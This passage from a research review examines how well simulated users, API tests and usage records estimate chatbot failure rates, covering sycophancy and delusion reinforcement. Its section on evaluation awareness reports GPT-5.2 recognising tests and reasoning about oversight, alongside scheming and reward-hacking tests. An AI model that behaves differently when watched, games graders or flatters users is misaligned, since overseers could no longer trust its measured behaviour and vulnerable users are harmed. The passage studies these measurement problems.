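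The low slopes for the course of action show that the simulation exaggerated the differences between scenarios, but they don't show whether it put the scenarios in roughly the right order. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the simulated patients were right either every time or never. If people's scores ranged from 30% to 60% and followed the same order as simulated scores from 0% to 100%, the slope would still be only 0.3. A rank correlation would have been a better test of the order.

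The all-or-nothing results also hide a risk that appeared with real users. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A test can easily miss this kind of inconsistency if simulated patients phrase their symptoms in much the same way each time.

### Whether the same failures appear

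The health trial also recorded where the conversations with people went wrong. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of these. The chatbots mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but participants left about half of these correct suggestions out of their final answers. The chatbots offered 2.2 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and participants weren't good at picking the right ones. The researchers didn't sort the simulated patients' failures in the same way, so it isn't clear from the trial how far they overlap with those of real people.

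Seshadri and colleagues did make such a comparison. They read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones, matched for difficulty, and decided who was responsible:

| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | Human customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The agent also made different errors with simulated customers than with people. It left out or misstated required information in 31.4% of tasks with simulated customers, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% across the groups of people. It took unnecessary actions in 5.6% of tasks with simulated customers, compared with 7.6% to 13.3% with people. A developer who read only the simulated failures would spend too much time on how the agent words its answers and too little on how it handles a customer who is confused or leaves something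 out.

However, the study itself may have caused some of the human customers' errors. Participants had to follow a written instruction with several conditions, and misreading it or carrying out only part of it counted as the customer's mistake. A real customer already knows which water bottle they want, so the 62.2% is probably too high for real use, and the true difference between simulated and real failures may be smaller than the one in the table. It could also be larger, since real customers do things that no instruction mentions.

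### Ranking chatbots

Neither τ-bench study can show whether simulated users rank agents correctly, because people talked to only one agent in each study. The strongest evidence on ranking comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine chatbots. In about half, the chatbot tutored the person on a maths problem, and in the rest it helped write a letter, a story or a blog post. People picked a problem or topic that interested them and rated the chatbot from 1 to 10 afterwards.

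GPT-4o then played each user in a new conversation with the same chatbot on the same task, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the chatbot. In one version, the simulator received only the task and some background. In others, it also received a profile of the person, which GPT-4o had extracted from the real conversation. A profile could include what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they interacted, for example whether they gave short answers or often asked for clarification.

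The researchers compared the simulated and human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of ratings give the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it across individual conversations, across the nine chatbots, and across 27 groups made by splitting each chatbot's conversations by difficulty or type of document.

| Task and simulator | Single conversations | 27 groups | 9 chatbots |
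|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, no profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Tutoring, best profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Writing, no profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Writing, best profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the middle column, where profiles raised the correlation to at least 0.70 for both tasks. This is a good result, because the grader also limits how high the correlation can go. When GPT-4o rated the human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. In tutoring, replacing the human grader had already lowered the correlation, and replacing the human user with a simulator lowered it only a little further.

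The last column is the relevant one for choosing a chatbot, and it differs greatly between the two tasks. In tutoring, even the simulator without a profile ranked the nine chatbots in almost the same order as people did. The correlation was 0.97, which means that only two pairs of adjacent chatbots were swapped. In writing, the correlation was low with or without a profile. But people had rated seven of the nine chatbots between 8.45 and 8.82, with 51 conversations each, so the human order among these seven may be largely due to chance. In tutoring, the human ratings ranged from 5.61 to 8.41, so there were real differences for the simulator to detect.

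Profiles made simulated messages more like people's but didn't improve the ranking of the tutors. Dou and colleagues also note that greater similarity to human messages did not always bring ratings closer to people's. Copying how a person interacted helped most in tutoring, while copying their spelling and grammar helped little. These findings fit the τ-bench results, in which simulated users often behaved realistically or gave accurate success rates, but not both.

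The rank correlation can be high even if the simulator's ratings are all too high, because adding two points to every rating leaves it unchanged. When GPT-4 Turbo tutored people, they found the right answer 65% of the time. When Dou and colleagues later tested it with their best simulator on problems of similar difficulty, the figure was 84%.

These results give some support to comparisons such as the one Kirgis and colleagues made between ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. If one chatbot is clearly worse, tests with simulated users will often show it. But a maths student is very different from someone who is losing touch with reality, and nobody has run the equivalent test for conversations about delusions.

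### When developers optimise against the simulator

A simulator that ranks existing chatbots well may stop doing so once a developer uses it to improve one of them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant by having each talk to a different simulated user. They rewarded replies that language-model graders scored highly. One simulated user was a prompted language model, and another was the same model after training on users' messages from WildChat.

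The assistant trained with the prompted simulator scored higher in conversations with that simulator, but people didn't notice the improvement. When 283 people compared assistants, they preferred this one to the untrained original only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the original 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the prompted simulator 57% of the time.

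UserLM was trained on WildChat in much the same way, and it was one of the worst simulators on τ-bench. The two results are compatible because the tasks are very different. On τ-bench, the simulated customer has to keep track of order numbers and detailed conditions, which a general assistant does well. Open-ended conversation involves less to keep track of, and it matters more that the simulator makes the requests that real users make. A simulator validated for one use may therefore be unsuitable for another.

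Suh and colleagues also found an inexpensive way to detect the problem, which is to test an assistant with a simulator that played no part in improving it. Assistants trained with a prompted simulator did much worse with the WildChat simulator, while the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator also did well with the prompted ones. Zhou and colleagues agree that consistent results across several simulators are reassuring, but warn that claims about real users still need to be checked with people.

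### Reasons to use simulated users anyway

In SimulatorArena, a tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and 9 cents with the best simulator. But developing and checking a simulator is expensive. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 collecting the human conversations and about $50,000 running language models. The simulator saves money later, when others can use it to test new chatbots.

Simulated users are also the same every time. The people in SimulatorArena chose their own tasks, so the nine chatbots didn't all get the same ones. Two people who used the same tutor on the same problem also gave different ratings 85% of the time. With simulators, the researchers could test 18 chatbots on identical tasks with identical users. Repeating the study with people a year later would require new participants, who might themselves cause any change in the scores.

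Zhou and colleagues suggest using both simulated and real users. Researchers would first use simulators to compare many agents, then have people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. They would report whether the ranking and the main conclusions hold. This would catch the kind of false progress that Suh and colleagues found, at a fraction of the cost of a full human study.

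The strongest argument for simulation is that some tests would put people at risk. The researchers in the health trial gave participants invented illnesses for this reason, and they recommend more realistic tests only once chatbots do well with the invented ones. For delusions and suicidal thoughts, researchers can hardly run the experiment with real users, because nobody could responsibly recruit people in a manic episode to find out whether a chatbot makes it worse. To check such a simulation against real users, researchers have to use past conversations.

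## How the tested system differs from the deployed chatbot

Even if simulated users behave exactly like real ones, a test can give the wrong rate if they talk to a different system. Researchers mostly test chatbots through the API, because a program can run thousands of conversations there cheaply, while almost everyone else uses the website or the app. Both routes may use the same language model, but the website and app add a product that the company has built around it. The model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

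### What a company adds to a model

A language model turns text into more text. A chatbot product surrounds it with other parts, and each of them can make an API test differ from what users experience:

- System prompt: hidden instructions that the company places before every conversation. An API request has none unless the developer writes some. The effect of such instructions also depends on the model. When Vishwarupe and colleagues tried four set-ups on three models, a prompt about helping users check the answers raised one model's score for this to the maximum and made no measurable difference to another's.
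- Memory: ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations and saved preferences, while an API test normally starts from nothing. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory makes delusion reinforcement worse, but their temporary chats could not show this.
- Tools: the website may search the web without being asked, while a model in the API searches only if the developer has set this up. A search may turn up a page that debunks a user's conspiracy theory, or one that promotes it.
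- Safety filters: separate programs that block certain messages or replies. In 2024, AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* reported that Gemini's web version had safeguards for questions about elections and its API version did not. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, also found systematic differences between the two routes in how Gemini and ChatGPT handled sensitive statements.
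- Routing: the product may pass a message to another model than the one the user selected. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API does the same.
- Updates: the company can change the model or any of these other parts without changing the product's name.

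### ChatGPT on the website and through the API

Kirgis and colleagues measured how much these differences matter in conversations about delusions. They took their fourteen openings from SpiralBench, an existing test that runs entirely through the API. For the API half, they used chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI offers specifically so that developers can examine how ChatGPT behaves on its website. For the other half, research assistants opened new paid accounts, pasted each of Kimi K2's messages into the ChatGPT website and pasted the replies back to Kimi K2.

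The table shows the strength of each behaviour per turn, averaged over the two human graders and 14 conversations, with standard errors in brackets. The negative behaviours are sycophancy, delusion reinforcement, escalation and harmful advice. The positive ones are pushback, de-escalation, redirection to safer topics and referral to help.

| Chatbot and route | All negative | Delusion reinforcement | Sycophancy | All positive | Help referral |
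|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 6.59 (0.84) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 (1.33) | 3.57 (0.71) | 1.66 (0.25) | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 1.02 (0.40) | 0.77 (0.26) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 (0.42) | 1.06 (0.25) | 0.78 (0.17) | 3.22 (0.66) | 0.85 (0.27) |

ChatGPT-4o behaved considerably worse through the API, where its score for negative behaviours was 5.3 points higher than on the website. If we treat the two sets of conversations as independent, the 95% interval for this difference is about 1.4 to 9.2, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The same is true of the paper's most striking figure, that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as much on the website. That ratio is 0.81 divided by 0.02, and the interval for the 0.81 alone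 is about 0.1 to 1.5.

ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API than on the website, the reverse of ChatGPT-4o. The differences for ChatGPT-5 could be due to chance, because their intervals include zero (−1.2 to 1.8 for negative behaviours and −0.2 to 3.9 for positive ones).

ChatGPT-5 performed better than ChatGPT-4o both in the API and on the website, but the size of the improvement differed. Negative behaviours fell by a factor of 6.5 in the API and 3.3 on the website. The score for help referral rose from almost nothing to 1.50 in the API, but only from 0.81 to 0.85 on the website. A researcher with only the API results would have reported a large improvement in help referral that website users did not get.

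Even on the website, chatbots with similar averages could behave differently over the course of a conversation. ChatGPT-4o referred users to help most often around turn 4 and less often after that, while ChatGPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. The API version of ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated much more than the website version at the start, but after turn 15 the two were about equally bad. A five-turn test would therefore have found a larger gap between them than a 20-turn test.

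The study can't show which part of the product caused the gap between the website and the API. One possibility is that the website passed some of the ChatGPT-4o conversations to GPT-5, which would make ChatGPT-4o look better there than in the API, as it did. OpenAI had announced routing for sensitive conversations, which could also explain why positive behaviours outweighed negative ones in three of the five website conversations about mania or psychosis but in none of the five about conspiracies. A safety instruction in the system prompt could produce the same pattern. The simulated user, Kimi K2, may also have widened the gap. It had instructions to follow the chatbot's lead, so a small difference in an early reply could make two conversations develop differently.

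### The same name two months later

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's from mid-August, using the same fourteen openings and GPT-5 as the grader. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October, under the same model name in the API, positive behaviour exceeded negative by a similar factor. The human graders, who scored only the October conversations, found 2.6 times as much positive behaviour as negative.

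A difference between the two test set-ups seems unlikely to explain the reversal. It would probably have affected both models, but ChatGPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same over those two months.

Other researchers have seen similar shifts. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorse a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In the next round of tests, the API version still scored 75, while the web version scored close to zero. Anyone who monitored only the API would have missed the drop. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeats questions on more than 400 social issues to track changes in what models refuse to discuss (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*).

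A chatbot's behaviour also varies while its model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic often changed more from week to week under the same model than when OpenAI replaced the model. Changes to the system prompt and in what users asked may both have contributed. Reports of a measured rate should therefore give the date as well as the model name.

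Kirgis and colleagues conclude that API tests are not enough to assess how chatbots affect people. They want companies to offer an API version that behaves as much like the website as possible, and to be open about updates. They also write that rapid changes to the chatbots make safety benchmarking "practically for naught". This seems too strong, since the better of the two chatbots also did better in the API tests. But those tests would have been a poor guide to how often either one misbehaves on the website.

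### Benchmark scores on three chatbots

Finding out whether the problem is general requires testing more than two ChatGPT models. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. They used a shortened set of 858 questions from six benchmarks of general abilities, such as maths and common sense. The other three benchmarks test social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy.

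The researchers tried to remove every difference they could control. They turned off memory and, where possible, web search, and opened a new chat for each question. They sent each question to the API and the website within seconds of each other, so that no update could happen in between. They asked every question five times on both and graded all the answers the same way.

All seven systems did worse on the website than through the API. The average gap was 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 5.6. Gemini 3 Flash Thinking had the smallest gap, at 1.9 points, and GPT-5.4 Thinking had the largest, at 4.6. The websites were also slightly less consistent. Two runs of the same question got the same grade 94.8% of the time on the websites, compared with 96.9% through the API.

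The gaps on some individual benchmarks were much larger than these averages. On WinoGrande, a test of what the words in a sentence refer to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% on the website. Sometimes the website score was higher. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant did about 3 points better there on a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a scene.

The sycophancy test had the largest average gap, and of the nine tests it most resembles the staged conversations in this field. It uses posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post comes in two versions, one by someone the forum judged to be in the right and one that tells the story from the other side. A chatbot counts as sycophantic on a pair if it tells both writers they did nothing wrong.

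| Chatbot | Sycophantic, API | Sycophantic, website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13.4% | 21.2% |

Six of the seven were more sycophantic on the website, Claude Haiku 4.5 twice as much. An API test would have made these chatbots look better than they are for users, whereas in the study by Kirgis and colleagues it made ChatGPT-4o look worse. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* also found gaps in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, endorsed the pseudo-scientific claim more on the web (35.7) than through the API (15.0). *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to seven models and found that the API versions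 gave less hostile answers than the website versions. Because the gap can run in either direction, no standard correction would turn an API rate into a website rate.

The rankings changed too. GPT-5.3 Instant was the most sycophantic of the seven through the API and the third least sycophantic on the website. The rank correlation between API and website averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. It was 0.96 on the factual knowledge test, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on one where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%. As with simulated users, large differences between chatbots usually remain when the setting changes, but small ones may not.

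### Trying to reproduce the website through the API

If researchers could recreate the website's settings in the API, they would not have to copy messages by hand. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding system prompts that people had collected and published online, though these prompts may be incomplete or out of date. The API's answers became about as inconsistent as those on the websites, but the accuracy gap between the two did not close.

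On the sycophancy test, the added prompt raised GPT-5.4 Thinking's API rate from 15.2% to 26.6%, close to the website's 24.4%. It raised Gemini 3 Flash Fast's rate from 14.2% to 44.1%, well past the website's 33.2%. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 20.8% to 12.0%, further from the website's 31.9%. Changing how randomly the models choose their words made no significant difference on either of the two benchmarks tested, and changing how long they could reason mattered in only one of eight cases.

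Even OpenAI, which has access to the whole system, has had trouble with this. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to messages from its past conversations, some failure rates differed considerably from those in production. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT.

Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each website used the same version of the model as the API, so different model versions may explain some of the gap. They also used single benchmark questions instead of conversations, and turned off memory and most tools. Real users have these features turned on, so the gap could be larger or smaller for them.

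### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

A model may also respond to the test itself. Suppose a researcher tests exactly the same system that users get, but the model recognises the staged conversation and is more careful than usual. The measured failure rate will then be too low. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of such evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, using three measures:

1. Detection when asked. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the complete record of a conversation or task and decided whether it came from real use or from a test.
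2. Stated awareness. Another model read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written before answering, and looked for explicit statements that someone was evaluating it.
3. Reasoning about oversight, which the researchers call metagaming. A monitor looked for any reasoning about how the model's overseers check or score its work.

They applied these measures to production traffic, to replayed conversations (real ones in which the model writes a new last reply) and to several kinds of traditional test. Some of these tests check for scheming (secretly working against the developer's or user's aims), others check for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score), and the rest measure abilities such as programming and maths.

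| Source | Detected as a test when asked | Stated awareness | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Ability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The traditional tests were almost always recognisable as tests, and replayed conversations looked about as natural as production traffic. The real conversations that the detector mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

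None of the tests in the table is a staged chat with an ordinary user, so the 99% figure does not measure how often models recognise staged conversations. The detector seems to have relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A conversation about lifts that stop at the right floor has no such features, though it may have other signs, since simulated users write differently from people. But a chatbot isn't specially trained to spot these differences, and in the Google study of shopping assistants, a language model without such training did little better than chance.

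### From detection to changed behaviour

A model that can identify a test when asked may not have considered that possibility while answering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes this objection to measures that ask the model directly, since the question itself raises the possibility of a test.

Williams and colleagues report results for fifteen separate sets of scheming tests. The detector labelled at least 99.6% of each set as tests, but in eight of the sets the monitor found no stated awareness of being tested. Most of the 26.8% average comes from a single large set, in which GPT-5.2 stated that it was being evaluated 43.7% of the time. That set is about sabotaging safety evaluations, so it naturally brings up the subject.

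A model that states no awareness may still have noticed, because it may not write down everything that influences its answer. This measure isn't available anyway for the two chatbots that Kirgis and colleagues tested, ChatGPT-4o and the Instant version of ChatGPT-5, because they reply without writing out their reasoning first.

Noticing a test does not necessarily change a model's answer. Williams and colleagues also had monitors rate, from 0 to 100, how much reasoning about oversight had influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in production. These ratings are a model's judgements about written reasoning, and nobody checked them by removing the awareness of oversight to see whether the decisions changed.

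Researchers can run that experiment by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity to make it treat its situation more or less like a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering changed safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also describes a model that researchers had trained to add extra labels to the code it wrote only during evaluations. Steering this model towards believing that it was in real use made it add fewer labels. Awareness of being tested can therefore affect behaviour, but these results don't show how much, or in which direction, it would change ChatGPT's.

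Evaluation awareness could make the failure rate measured in staged conversations too low or too high. A chatbot that detects signs of a test may respond more carefully, or it may treat a strange story as harmless role-play and go along with it. In one conversation staged by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user called a crisis line, rode in an ambulance and arrived at a hospital, apparently typing to ChatGPT-5 the whole time. The researchers consider ChatGPT-5's positive responses throughout a sign that it lacks a grip on reality, but a model that had recognised the story as fictional might have written the same replies.

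Comparisons between chatbots can also be misleading if one recognises tests more often than the other. Part of a new model's apparent improvement could then come from recognising tests more often, and that part would disappear in real use. A researcher can check for this by removing suspicious details from the scenarios, such as the ambulance ride, and testing both chatbots again. If one chatbot's failure rate rises much more than the other's, the original comparison probably depended on those details.

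## Records of real use and how to reweight a test set to match them

A test can estimate the conditional rates *r*(*z*) in the prevalence formula, but the weights *w*(*z*) have to come from records of what people ask. Outsiders can use two large public collections of conversations, the summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their own traffic, and chat histories that users donate. Each source leaves out many users, and the mix of uses differs widely between them.

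### Two public collections

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 1,039,785 chatbot conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses, recorded between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. The researchers put two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Neither required an account. Before chatting, users had to accept a data collection agreement, then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish the conversations.

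About 59% of these conversations consist of one message and one reply, and only 3.7% go beyond ten exchanges, so 20-turn conversations like those of Kirgis and colleagues must be even rarer. In the random subset that Sheahan and Carroll used, 3% of the samples were a single greeting.

WildChat leaves out people who were unwilling to have their conversations published, which probably includes many with something private to discuss. Those who took part were also unusual. Zhao and colleagues expect that most worked in IT or had similar interests, and some came from Reddit forums where people had shared the link. Anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted to write things they wouldn't write elsewhere. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, mostly for sexual content, compared with 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that users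 chose to post online.

A few heavy users can also account for many of the messages in a rare category. One jailbreak prompt for erotic stories appears 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 users, so its share of messages would greatly overstate the share of users who sent it.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected between April and August 2023 on a free website where people could try and compare 25 models. Users consented by accepting the terms of use. Almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model that the site offered by default, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4.

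Many visitors came to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. Zheng and colleagues also found many near-identical prompts that scripts had probably submitted in bulk, and they warn that the mix of topics may not match real use. The mix also differed between models on the same site. The moderation filter flagged at least one user message in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B and 22.8% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B.

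Neither collection shows how people use images, uploaded files or a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, because these services lacked those features. Both collections end before May 2024.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI has far better data on ChatGPT than any outsider. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025. To protect privacy, no researcher read them. A program removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message by topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers compared the model's labels with human judgements on WildChat conversations because they could not do so on the private messages.

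The study covers only individual plans, not those for companies and universities. It also excludes deleted conversations, logged-out users, users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and accounts that OpenAI had banned or that were no longer active. Some of these exclusions probably matter more for sensitive subjects than for recipes, because people may delete conversations that embarrass or worry them.

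Users who gave their age as under 18 are missing too. The accounts that the Center for Countering Digital Hate opened for its invented 13-year-olds would therefore not appear in these data, and the study can't be used to weight that test. The OpenAI sample that Williams and colleagues used also lacks temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

The researchers picked conversations at random and took one message from each, so a conversation with 100 messages could contribute no more than a conversation with two. They then adjusted the results to the total number of messages sent each day. The published percentages are presented as shares of messages, but they may be closer to shares of conversations. This could matter for delusional conversations if they are unusually long.

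OpenAI's *Signals individual data* extends the figures to September 2026. It still covers only individual accounts and excludes Codex. OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

Anthropic studies its chatbot Claude with a system called Clio, which uses automated classifiers to sort conversations into thousands of topics. According to Chatterji and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers checked the results by hand on 100 conversations flagged for review and 100 random ones. Earlier editions of the company's usage reports each relied on a seven-day sample, but Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) draws on a continuous one. Its results show that a sample of only a few days can mislead. Personal use rose from about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were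 eight times as common as on an average day in May.

Anthropic also writes that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more of Claude's use now consists of long tasks in products such as Claude Code. A researcher estimating how often Claude misbehaves has to decide whether to include these tasks in the target population.

### Donated chats

Some users, including people who experienced delusions, have exported their chat histories and given them to researchers. These histories can show months of conversation with the real product, including the long exchanges that are rare in WildChat. But users choose whether to donate, and those harmed by a chatbot may be especially keen to do so or too ashamed to. Researchers can therefore use donated chats to study how a kind of conversation develops, but not to estimate what share of all use it makes up.

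### How far the records disagree

The topic shares of WildChat and ChatGPT are roughly comparable:

| Topic | WildChat, 2023–24 | ChatGPT, July 2024 | ChatGPT, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 61.9% | 36% | 24% |
| Looking up information | 6.3% | 14% | 24% |
| Programming, maths and data | 12.8% | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 0% | 2% | 7% |

The WildChat figures cover the opening messages of the English conversations in a sample of 1,000. Some of the gap may come from how the categories are defined, since WildChat's writing category includes any help with writing as well as fiction. Chatterji and colleagues also ran their own classifier on 100,000 WildChat messages and published the labels, so researchers can separate differences in definition from differences in use.

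Within a year, ChatGPT's mix of uses changed almost as much as it had differed from WildChat's at the start. The share of messages related to work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025, and the decline continued until December, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). Claude's mix changes too. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic on the Claude website in November to 19% in February.

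Programming's share varies most between the records. It accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but Anthropic put it at 36% of its Claude sample in September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* gives 35% for February 2026. Most questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M are about programming and software. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap between ChatGPT and Claude partly to different users, and partly to Anthropic's earlier work counting only conversations that might relate to a job.

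Definitions also matter within one company. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sorted chat conversations by what Claude had produced, and code and technical work made up only about a sixth of them. Weighting a test of coding advice with LMSYS-Chat-1M could give programming more than ten times the weight it has in ChatGPT.

In the earlier comparison of climate questions, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M had almost the same mix of topics. So two records can have a very similar mix of topics within a subject even when that subject is more common in one record than in the other.

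### Post-stratification and importance weights

Once a researcher has chosen a record, the simplest way to use it is post-stratification. The researcher takes the failure rate for each kind of conversation from the test and that kind's share of conversations from the record, then puts both into the prevalence formula.

Importance weighting does the same thing one conversation at a time. Each test conversation *x* receives the weight

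$$\omega(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of such a conversation in real use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. A conversation that is ten times as common in the test as in real use counts for a tenth. If *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i\, y_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

If *p* and *q* depend only on the kind of conversation, this gives the same answer as post-stratification.

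Unequal weights make a sample less informative, because a few conversations then determine most of the result. The effective sample size shows how much is left:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \omega_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2}$$

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of conversations. If one conversation has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1. The formula accounts only for the weights. When conversations also share scenarios, the design effect lowers the effective size further.

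### A worked example

Suppose a researcher stages 100 conversations. In 50 of them the simulated user makes an ordinary request, and the chatbot never fails. In the other 50 the user is in distress, and the chatbot fails 20 times. The raw failure rate is 20%. Suppose also that distress makes up 0.2% of real conversations.

| | Ordinary | Distress |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the test | 0 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
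| Share of the test | 50% | 50% |
| Share of real use | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Weight per conversation | 1.996 | 0.004 |
| Contribution to the estimate | 0% | 0.08% |

The weighted estimate is 0.08%, or eight failures in 10,000 conversations. The effective sample size is about 50, because the distress conversations now have very little weight. With 90 distress conversations and 10 ordinary ones, the effective sample size would have been about 10.

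The usual normal approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.11%, but only because it treats the failure rate of ordinary conversations as exactly zero. No failures in 50 ordinary conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, and such conversations make up almost all of real use. The overall rate could therefore be as high as about 5.9%, more than 70 times the estimate of 0.08%. If one of the 50 ordinary conversations had failed, the estimate would have been 2.1%.

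Staging more distress conversations would barely help, because the upper limit would stay near 5.8% even if the researcher knew their failure rate exactly. The researcher would need about 3,750 ordinary conversations without a failure to bring the limit for that group down to 0.08%, so a test set for estimating prevalence should consist almost entirely of ordinary conversations.

The 0.2% estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI reports that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, which would lower the estimate to 0.02%. Chatterji and colleagues classify 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection, which would raise it to 0.76%. But most people who ask about a relationship are not in crisis, so the 40% failure rate would no longer apply.

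### Where weighting fails

Weighting can't correct for kinds of conversation that are missing from the test. If *q*(*x*) is zero, there are no results to reweight, and nothing in the calculation shows that they are missing. For example, images and other media account for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. Suppose a text-only test estimates a failure rate of 0.08% for everything else. With no information about these messages, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the chatbot never fails on them, to 7.9%, if it always does. A researcher can either report this range or limit the claim to text conversations.

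Differences within a kind of conversation cause a less obvious error. Suppose 80% of real users in distress are upset about an exam or an argument, and the chatbot fails them 2% of the time. The other 20% are in acute crisis, and it fails them 40% of the time. The true failure rate for distress is then 9.6%. A researcher who stages only acute crises will measure 40% and, even after giving distress its correct 0.2% weight, overestimate its contribution to the overall failure rate by a factor of about four.

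Dividing conversations into finer categories reduces this error but leaves fewer test conversations in each. Chatterji and colleagues sort ChatGPT messages into 24 categories, which would leave a test of 100 conversations with about four per category. The researcher would also need a reliable figure for each category's share of real use, and companies rarely publish these figures for sensitive subjects.

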